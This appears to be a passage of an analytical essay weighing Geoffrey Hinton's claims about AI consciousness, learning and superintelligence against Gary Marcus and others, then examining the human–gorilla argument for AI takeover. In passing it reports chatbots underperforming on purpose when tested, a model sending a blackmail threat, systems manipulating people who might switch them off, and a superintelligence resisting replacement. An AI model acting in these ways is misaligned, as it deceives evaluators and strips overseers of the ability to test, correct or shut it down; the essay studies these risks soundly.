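In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus added himself to the transcript as a third speaker and accused Hinton of contradicting himself. He asked how machines could have experiences in the same sense as people if they were not conscious. Hinton could have replied that experience doesn't require self-awareness, since a mouse may feel pain without ever thinking about itself. But that reply fits badly with "in the same sense as people", because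 people have both experience and self-awareness.

Hinton has since changed his mind about current systems. "I believe they're already conscious," he said in June 2026, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. His evidence was that chatbots sometimes perform worse on purpose during tests, or ask whether someone is testing them. Researchers describe such a chatbot as "aware" of the test, and Hinton said that in ordinary speech, being aware means being conscious.

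This relies heavily on the word "aware", which people also use for merely having information, as when they call a navigation system aware of a traffic jam. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) makes the same objection, that recognising an evaluation and adjusting its answers does not show that a system has subjective experiences. But the behaviour matters for safety whether or not the system has such experiences, because if it acts differently when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will act afterwards.

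Hinton also makes a more philosophical argument. He thinks most people misunderstand what subjective experience is. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) describes a Toronto lecture in which one of the questions was whether AI has it. In his lectures, Hinton imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and when the chatbot tries to point at an object, the arm points to the wrong place. After learning about the prism, the chatbot says that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot is using "subjective experience" exactly as people do, to describe how the world would have to be for its senses to be right.

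The example shows that a machine could use the phrase correctly and usefully. Someone who believes that experience also involves a feeling will say that Hinton has left out the feeling, which is the point in dispute. Whether machines have such feelings matters a great deal to the question of their rights, but it has little bearing on whether they could take control.

### Hinton's comparison of chatbots and brains

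When Pelley asked whether AI systems learn better than people, Hinton replied that the largest chatbots of 2023 had about one trillion connections, while a human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do", he said, which suggested to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

A neural network consists of simulated neurons joined by connections of different strengths. Hinton explains in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that a brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and that the basic problem in building a network is deciding which connections to strengthen and which to weaken. The usual solution is to let the network make a prediction, measure the error, and calculate which small change to each connection would have reduced that error. The computer makes all those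 changes at once and moves on to the next example.

By Hinton's figures, even a chatbot that knew only as much as one person would hold a hundred times as much knowledge per connection as that person's brain. He attributes this to the machine having a better learning method than the brain. But nobody knows the brain's method, as Hinton himself says in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed. He has spent his life on the question and still cannot say how a brain knows which connections to strengthen. He is therefore inferring that the machine's method is better from its better result, which could have another cause.

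A chatbot may know more than a person simply because it has studied about a thousand times as much text. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in fewer than four billion words in 70 years, while companies train large language models on trillions. A method that needs that much text is in one respect worse than the brain's, because it learns less from each example, although it stores more knowledge in each connection. Storing more knowledge matters most on subjects people have already written a lot about, and learning more from each example matters most in new situations.

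### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton's other argument, probably the more important one, is about sharing. He made it in talks around the time he left Google. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, writes that Hinton left partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton also explains why digital intelligence might have an unexpected advantage.

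To get this advantage, a company runs thousands of identical copies of a network on different computers. Each copy processes different text and calculates how its connections should change. The computers average those changes and apply the result to every copy. Each copy therefore learns something from all the text, although it processed only a small part of it.

This works because the copies are identical, so a given connection does the same job in each. Every human brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, and people have to put what they know into words instead. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, or about a hundred bits in a sentence of a hundred letters. Copies that exchange even one bit for each of a trillion connections share as much information as ten billion such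 sentences carry.

That figure exaggerates the difference, because most of the changes are tiny and many are redundant. But even if only one bit in a million were useful, each exchange would still carry as much useful information as ten thousand sentences. A network can also outlast its hardware, since engineers can save the connection strengths and load them onto another computer. A person's knowledge dies with them, except what they have taught or written down.

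This pooling happens only during training. When a company releases a chatbot, it normally fixes the connections, so a copy that learns something from a user does not pass it on to the others. Copies that work together communicate in text, as people do. Pooling therefore helps explain how chatbots came to know so much, but it does not yet give them a shared mind that learns continuously from everything its copies do.

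### Marcus's reply

Marcus thought Pelley should have challenged Hinton more. He objected to comparing the number of connections in brains and chatbots because the two kinds of connection are so different. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and it matters which types a connection joins, whereas chatbots have nothing comparable. This is a good reason to ignore the ratio of 100 to 1, but it weakens Hinton's conclusion less. If each biological connection can do more than an artificial one, the brain has an even larger advantage in capacity, which makes it more surprising that a chatbot can recall so much.

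Marcus's better objection is that a lot of what chatbots produce is not knowledge. One had recently made up a vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the House of Representatives, and another had produced the claim that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. A chatbot could name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son, though a person who knew the first fact would know the second. Any count of a chatbot's knowledge has to subtract its errors and allow for the user's difficulty in spotting them.

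Hinton answers that people also constantly invent details and believe them. Marcus complains in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that Hinton used him as the example. Hinton is right that an occasional invention does not prove a lack of understanding, since everyone makes things up sometimes. But people rarely make up a claim that a stranger has a chicken. How often a mind makes things up, and whether it can notice and check, are reasonable tests of how well it understands.

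They also disagreed about whether predicting text well requires understanding it. Chatbots learn by predicting the next word, and Hinton argued that they must understand the sentence to do this very accurately. Marcus replied that someone with a large enough collection of Ancient Greek texts could predict the next word fairly well by finding a similar passage, without understanding Greek. He conceded that language models do more than look things up. The answer then depends on how the models handle problems unlike any in their training data.

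Hinton's demonstration is very little evidence about reasoning in general, because it was a single riddle that he chose himself. He told GPT-4 that his rooms were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. Marcus pointed out that CBS showed this success and none of the failures that other researchers had collected.

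Marcus still agreed with Hinton about much of the danger. He accepted that nobody fully understands how these networks work, that they could manipulate the people who might switch them off, and that nobody can guarantee safety. He worried more about people misusing AI than about machines wanting power. He also noted that a system could escape control because it does not really know what it is doing, and that machines do not have to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous.

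### Can minds be ranked at all?

Hinton and Marcus disagree about where machines belong on a scale of intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies that the scale exists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, which differs for each kind of mind. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans. He adds that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything.

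In a related point, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers are wrong to treat success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. Computers beat people at chess long before they could do things small children find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room. A machine's success at tasks people find hard is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do tasks people find easy.

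A single ranking of intelligence is less arbitrary among people. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score can be a useful measure of a person. Machines are developed differently and need not follow the same pattern. A person who passes a difficult law exam can almost certainly plan a birthday party, but nobody can assume the same of a machine without checking.

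Much depends on the choice of tasks. For example, a machine and a person might take two tests, one in mathematics and one in handling unfamiliar situations.

| | Mathematics | Unfamiliar situations | Average, equal weights | Average, 30% mathematics and 70% unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 56.5 |
| Person | 50 | 80 | 65 | 71 |

The machine is more intelligent by the first average and the person by the second. If w is the weight on mathematics, the two averages are

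Machine: 95w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 55w

Person: 50w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 30w

These are equal when w is about 0.47. The machine comes first if mathematics counts for more than about 47% of the total, and the person comes first if it counts for less. The scores don't determine which weight to choose, so Kelly is right about this pair.

If engineers raise the machine's score for unfamiliar situations from 40 to 75, the person is still better at that task, but the machine now comes first overall unless mathematics counts for less than 10%. If the score rises above 80, the machine comes first whatever the weights. Different mixtures of ability prevent a ranking only while each side keeps an advantage that matters. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be so far ahead in nearly everything that the choice of weights would hardly affect the ranking.

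The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on so broad a lead. It concerns control, so the abilities that matter most are the ones on Carlsmith's list that bring power, such as hacking and persuasion. If machines became far better than people at all of these, people's remaining advantage at tasks like folding laundry would offer little protection. In one well-known experiment, a young chimpanzee remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, but this advantage has not given chimpanzees any more power. The trade-offs Kelly describes are real, but they apply to designs with fixed resources. A machine that fills a warehouse can be good at more things than a brain that uses about as much energy as a dim light bulb.

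The critics still have a strong point, because many projects fail if any one part fails, and averages tend to hide this. If we treat the scores in the table as independent percentage chances of success, then on a plan that requires solving a mathematical problem and then coping with a surprise, the machine succeeds 38% of the time (0.95 × 0.40) and the person 40% (0.50 × 0.80). The machine is slightly worse at carrying out the plan despite its higher average. One serious weakness could hold back a machine that outperforms people on most tests, for as long as the weakness lasts.

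"Superintelligence means smarter than people," Hinton said in October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. This definition doesn't specify which tasks count, and what the evidence from current systems shows depends heavily on which ones do.

### Was Hinton's five-year forecast right?

Hinton told Pelley that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". The five years end in October 2028. Marcus had reason to be wary of the forecast. In 2016 Hinton had said it was "quite obvious" that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon be so good at reading scans. Seven years later, by Marcus's count, machines had replaced no radiologists.

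The forecast has done well in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, and very few people could solve even one of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the tier was released in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the collection in between and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the difference.

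ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of how a system handles unfamiliar problems. Players get small interactive games without instructions and have to work out both the rules and the aim. The test is run by the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, who argued against Good's argument. People can solve every game, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%.

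*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two results for Astra from the same day. Each score depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game.

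The lower figure is a better measure of what the model can do by itself, while the higher one is more useful for judging what a company can do with it, since a company will use whatever software works best. People also do better with a notebook, and Chollet's own argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings is another reason not to dismiss the 99.9%. However, success at these games does not show that the same software would help as much in a hospital or a negotiation.

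Research has proved harder. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the agents struggled with reasoning that the mathematics tests leave out, where nobody supplies a precise question with a checkable answer.

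Hinton says AI has progressed quickly in mathematics because a system can propose a statement, try to prove it, and learn from the attempt. Google DeepMind's Go programs improved in much the same way, by playing against themselves instead of copying experts. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton expects language models to do something similar with everything they know. If a model reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, at least one of them must be wrong, so the model has something to correct without any new data.

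This could work, but it is less powerful outside mathematics. A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what, so a model could remove it by giving up the true belief. A set of beliefs can also be consistent and false. A proof checker settles such doubts in mathematics, but in medicine or politics someone usually has to gather evidence.

With two years left, the forecast looks right about difficult mathematical problems with definite answers, and probably about many unfamiliar puzzles. The evidence does not yet support it for research that includes choosing the question and judging the result.

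### From "things" to "alien beings"

In the 2023 transcript, Hinton called AI systems "things", while Pelley asked about "beings". Hinton later adopted Pelley's word. The Logic's *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech* reports that he spoke at the 2024 Nobel banquet of digital beings that are smarter than people. The word "alien" had been added by July 2025, when Digital Watch summarised a public interview with him under the title *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

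The word became central to his warnings in 2026. At the Sana AI Summit in New York in May, he compared the arrival of AI to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, which had made people seem less special. He said that "there’s a lot more to a being than intelligence" and complained that companies were putting very little effort into making AI care about people. In October he told *The Guardian* that people were creating beings of a different kind, according to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026). *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) presents his remarks as an answer to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions.

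Marcus objected as soon as he heard the May version. In *New interview with Geoff Hinton*, he wrote that researchers who build language models "are NOT creating beings" and called their products interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. When a chatbot says it is sad, it is imitating what sad people write. Marcus thinks Hinton looks only at the words and ignores how the system produced them. The chatbot's words come from a vast amount of text rather than from experience of the world, as a person's do.

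This is a strong objection to Hinton's claim that chatbots are conscious. Similar outputs can come from very different processes, and a system trained on human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Chatbots' conversation is therefore poor evidence that they have experiences. The objection does not prove that they have none, because a system could learn by imitation and still have experiences.

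Lichtenberg seems mistaken to suggest that "much of the urgency deflates" if Hinton is wrong about beings. If a language model with access to email sends a blackmail threat only because it is playing a ruthless businessman, the role-play does not make the recipient any safer. Marcus took the danger seriously in 2023 while denying that chatbots understand anything.

His objection does expose an assumption encouraged by the word "being", which, like "species", suggests a creature with interests of its own. A very capable program might have no such interests, but a listener who hears about "the second most intelligent beings" will naturally picture a rival. Pelley asked Hinton why machines would want to take over. Without claiming that they would, Hinton replied that it would be great to stop them ever wanting to, but that "it’s not clear we can".

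## Gorillas and humans: does intelligence explain who controls whom?

Machines more intelligent than people will end up in control only if intelligence brings control. The evidence that it does comes mainly from one case, humans' power over other animals.

### Three versions of the comparison

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares humans with gorillas and other animals. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. This "modest" advantage in general intelligence, he writes, led to language, technology and complex societies, and it compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last. He argues that if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on them, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The comparison does not establish whether the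 machines would treat people well.

Stuart Russell named the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book, he points out that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the human line about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". He asks whether humans can keep both their supremacy and their autonomy alongside more intelligent machines.

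Richard Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) warns that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species", a claim about power that does not depend on ranking minds by intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. Ngo argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He expects AI systems to become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control.

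Ngo thinks that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that four things will happen:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks these claims by his confidence in them, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build such systems, and next most confident that misaligned agents of this kind would gain control. He is least confident that the systems will pursue large-scale goals. Ngo also writes that human success depended on "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as on intelligence. On that account, a machine with the intelligence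 but not the drive would lack one of the two things that put humans in charge.

### Children and apes take the same tests

Human intelligence could have led to control over gorillas in two ways. Each person might be a better thinker than any ape. Or people might be unusually good at learning from one another, so that each can use what millions of others have worked out.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to children and apes. They tested 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but could not yet read. They also tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

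Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach food. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds. If humans specialise in learning from others, the children should have led mainly on the social tasks, because they were still too young to have learned much from their culture.

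| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, while the children scored twice as high on the social ones. With the stick, 74% of the chimpanzees got the reward, compared with 23% of the children.

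Much of the social gap comes from one kind of test, learning from a demonstration, which accounts for a third of the social score but consisted of only three trials. Without it, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better than the apes on some physical tasks, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts.

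Another problem is that the experimenters were human, so the children watched a member of their own species and the apes did not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that this mattered, and that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects.

The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Ravens may be as clever as chimpanzees, but if the tests can't detect a difference between the two, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weaker evidence that they are equally intelligent.

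The largest uncertainty concerns age. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and still had much of their development ahead. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to what people learn from others as they grow, but a slowly maturing brain could also contribute. Nobody can separate the two causes by experiment, because that would require raising a child without any human culture.

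### Henrich: the power of accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich takes the cultural explanation further in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people dominate because groups have built up knowledge over many generations, and that a person without that knowledge is a rather helpless animal.

Lost explorers are some of his best evidence. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo without following the whole local procedure. They grew weaker although they ate plenty of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had the same kind of brain as their hosts but lacked their knowledge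 of how to prepare the local food.

Economic history also suggests that brainpower alone explains little. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that economies doubled in size about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Farming economies grew nearly 250 times as fast as hunter-gatherer economies, and industrial economies grew more than 140 times as fast as farming ones. Estimates for the distant past are rough, but human brains cannot have improved by anything like those factors over the same period. Bostrom attributes the faster growth to larger and denser populations, which had more ideas and spread them more easily.

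Henrich's best-known example is much more disputed. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the few thousand people on the island used far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. They had no bone tools, although archaeologists have found some at older Tasmanian sites. Henrich proposed in 2004 that the population had been too small to keep up its more difficult skills.

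Suppose that everyone who learns to make bone needles copies the best needle maker. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few get lucky and improve on the method, and a larger group will contain more lucky learners. In Henrich's model, the expected change in the best maker's skill from one generation to the next is

β(0.577 + ln N) − α

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β measures how much the learners' results vary. If α is nine times β, skill improves only in a population above about 4,500. If α is eight times β, the threshold falls to about 1,700. A population of 4,000 would therefore lose the skill in the first case and improve it in the second. Nobody has measured α or β for Tasmanian crafts, so the model shows how isolation could have cost people their tools, but not that it did.

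The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on the size of their population. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence does not support a general link between population size and the complexity of a culture. Tasmanians may have given up bone tools because they no longer needed them. Some mainland tools may also date from after the separation, in which case the islanders never had them. Henrich's wider argument could still hold without Tasmania, since the example of the explorers does not depend on it.

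Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because other animals lack the kind of brain needed to learn from people on the scale that humans do. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua never learned to speak, though the boy began to imitate her calls.

Brains and culture probably shaped each other. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* sets out two explanations of why human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the past few million years, even though larger brains made birth harder. Larger brains may have helped them outwit rivals, or helped them learn from their group. Some evidence from apes suggests that social learning and individual problem-solving go together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from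 two species living in similar conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) also finds support among chimpanzees and orangutans for the idea that "culture makes you smart".

Intelligence was necessary for human control, but it worked mainly by letting people store and combine what they learned. People with modern brains lived by hunting and gathering for over 90% of their history, and during that time they controlled far less of the planet than they do today.

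### Elephants, moths and rats

If intelligence generally brought control, one would expect more intelligent animals to control less intelligent ones. AI Impacts objects that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Elephants don't dominate beetles either, and dung beetles even benefit from having elephants around.

One reasonable reply is that elephants and moths hardly ever want the same thing, so there is no contest for either to win. But when elephants do compete with other animals, for example at a waterhole, they usually win because of their size, so the general rule still doesn't hold.

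A better reply is that intelligence brings little control until a species passes a threshold, the ability to accumulate knowledge. Young elephants learn from their elders, but each generation starts from roughly the same place. Human knowledge compounds, as Bostrom says, so a modest difference in ability eventually had enormous effects. On this view, elephants and moths are both below the threshold, so we can't learn what happens above it by comparing them.

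Under this defence, the claim that greater intelligence brings control depends on a single case, because only one living species is above the threshold. That case cannot show whether a mind far above the threshold would gain control over minds already past it. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, but they are a doubtful second case because their brains were about as large as ours and archaeologists still disagree about why they died out.

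A different difficulty is that people have fought rats, cockroaches and mosquitoes for centuries without eliminating them. These pests are small and numerous, breed quickly, and live in places that people want to keep. Enough poison to kill every rat in a city would also kill many pets and some children.

Eight billion people living in nearly every climate are harder to eliminate than a few thousand gorillas in one forest, which offers some reassurance about extinction. But people breed slowly, as gorillas do, and could not replace their losses in a few months as rats can. A machine would also avoid some of the limits people face in fighting rats, because it does not need clean air or food.

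Rats survive in London, but they have no influence on where the city builds its next railway. If people lived among machines as rats live among people, they would avoid extinction but lose control over the future.

### What the cultural explanation means for AI

AI Impacts lists culture as an objection to the species argument. If humans dominate because they communicate and store information, a machine would not gain control merely by being more intelligent than any one person. It would have to outdo a civilisation, with its libraries, laboratories and governments. Like Chollet's point about surroundings, this objection counts mainly against the idea that a single brilliant machine could take control on its own.

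But AI systems can start from human culture, because companies train language models on a large share of what people have written. Engineers can also copy a trained system, and Ngo expects copying and AI systems learning from each other to be important in getting from human-level AI to superintelligence.

When one computer copies a program to another, the copy is exactly as good as the original, so α in Henrich's model is zero. Knowledge stored this way cannot decay as Tasmanian toolmaking may have done, however few copies there are. But if every copy is the same and does the same work, β is also zero, and the formula predicts no improvement. Copying spreads skills quickly, but improving them requires variety, such as different experiences or different attempts at the same problem.

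AI systems also inherit only part of human culture, because much of it consists of practical skills and habits that nobody has written down. The Yandruwandha procedure for preparing nardoo worked whether or not anyone could explain the chemistry, and a written recipe might have left out an essential step. A system trained on text might similarly not know some of what it takes to run a factory. It could learn this by working in factories, but that takes time and requires people to let it in.

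Being identical does not guarantee cooperation either. Two copies of a system might each try to complete their own task at the other's expense, just as human twins may want the same inheritance. Copies would coordinate most easily if they shared one goal for the world, rather than each having a goal for itself.

If the cultural explanation is right, the intelligence of any single machine matters less, and the number of machines, their access to knowledge and their ability to work together matter more. If companies deploy millions of copies that can share discoveries, the machines will have the same kind of advantage over humans that humans have over gorillas. A very capable system that works alone, without records or collaborators, would be more like Burke and Wills.

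### Extinction, confinement or protection

Humans have treated less powerful animals in many different ways, so the comparison with gorillas does not point to a single outcome.

Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reported in 2004 that more than 150 genera (groups of related species) of animals heavier than 44 kilograms lived on the continents 50,000 years ago. At least 97 had died out by 10,000 years ago. The researchers concluded that humans contributed to the losses on some continents, and that in the Northern Hemisphere human activity and climate change together determined when and where animals died out.

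Hunters could have wiped out a species without advanced weapons or any wish to do so. If a population of large animals can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 4%, it shrinks by about 1% a year. That is too slow for anyone to notice, but it reduces 10,000 animals to fewer than 70 in 500 years. The same hunting would make no difference to a species that could double its numbers in a year. The outcome therefore depended on the animals' breeding rate as well as the hunters' intelligence.

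Afflictor's *An Inferior Intelligence Will Always Depend On A Superior One* reposts an interview with Bostrom that relates his comparison to the killing of Harambe, a gorilla at Cincinnati Zoo, in 2016. Staff who had looked after Harambe shot him when a small boy got into his enclosure. He was safe as long as his safety did not conflict with something the keepers valued more. The interviewer concludes that an inferior intelligence will always depend on a superior one for its survival, but "always" is too strong, since rats survive without our help.

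People also protect animals. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Rangers guard them and remove snares, and vets treat the injured. Elsewhere, hunting, forest clearance and disease have greatly reduced gorilla numbers, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists both gorilla species as critically endangered. How well gorillas do therefore depends largely on what people nearby do, as Bostrom's comparison suggests.

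It is not obvious what good protection would be. In a series of imaginary memoirs, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes humans aligned with ants. One of them builds a bridge for his colony and then rushes off to spear an anteater, caring more about killing it than about his own safety. Conitzer asks how anyone could have aligned humans with ants in a way that ants could consider a success, and finds no completely satisfactory answer.

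Even good protection would not give people a say in their future. Edoardo Campanella argues in the Taipei Times that people should care even more about preserving their autonomy than about their supremacy. A small country beside a powerful neighbour can run its own affairs without being supreme. Mountain gorillas have neither autonomy nor supremacy, because people decide where their park ends. Whether humans could keep their autonomy without supremacy would depend on what goals the machines had and whether anyone could hold them to an agreement.

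### Gorillas did not design humans

The largest difference between the two cases is that people will design the machines, whereas gorillas did not design humans or choose what humans would care about. Carlsmith raises the same point about chimpanzees.

Campanella finds this more troubling than reassuring. He warns that humans risk producing a machine that outsmarts them "not by accident, but by design". But people who build something deliberately can also test it, change it or decide not to build it. Gorillas, who can't blame themselves for what happened to them, had none of these options.

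Bostrom recognises this difference in his preface, writing that "we get to build the stuff". In principle, people could build a superintelligence that protected human values. He doubts this will be easy, and thinks there may be only one chance, because a hostile superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The publisher's summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the advantage as getting to "make the first move". Moving first is a weaker advantage than controlling the design, since the player who moves first in chess can still lose.

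Bostrom's book opens with a fable that fits AI better than the gorilla comparison does. Some sparrows decide to find an owl egg and raise the owl to help them build nests. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. An elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. The flock flies off to search, and the two or three sparrows who stay behind find that taming is hard to study without an owl to practise on.

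Today's researchers are better off than those sparrows because they can practise on existing AI systems. They can give a system a goal, watch what it does and correct the training. This practice helps only to the extent that methods that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. A young owl too small to hurt a sparrow may not reveal how it will behave when fully grown.

Russell's reply to the disanalogy is that designing a machine protects people only if they know what objective to give it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that nobody can write down everything people care about, completely and correctly. His example is social media, where companies set algorithms to get more clicks. Russell says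 the algorithms did this partly by changing what users wanted, with disastrous results for democracy. Researchers disagree about how much political harm social media has done, but getting more clicks is clearly different from serving users' interests.

To make AI safe, Russell proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

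Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it lets the person stop the plan, and the person can tell whether the plan is good, the expected value is 6 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The machine does better by deferring because the person has information it lacks.

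This reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good. It also weakens if people make mistakes. In the example, if a person misjudges both good and bad plans 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 2 points (0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10), the same as going ahead without asking. A machine that was much better than people at judging its own plans would have little such reason to obey them, unless its designers had also made it value people's right to decide.

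Companies already follow part of Russell's advice by training chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, rather than trying to list everything a chatbot should care about. This reduces the need to write a perfect objective by hand. But Ngo argues that the training objective should be seen as a tool for shaping a system's motivations, not as a specification of the goals it will have. For example, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception and are content to have few children or none. Even if designers stated exactly the right objective, they would still have to find out whether the trained system had adopted it.

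## Ants, chickens and harm without malice

A machine able to take control would be a threat only if something led it to use that ability against people. Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton used comparisons with animals to explain how such a machine could harm people without the hatred or ambition that usually motivates machines in films.

### Hawking's anthill

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered written questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints in full a question from a teacher whose students kept bringing up *The Terminator*. The teacher told them that software has no motives and no "evil morality", and that the danger lies in complicated code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases.

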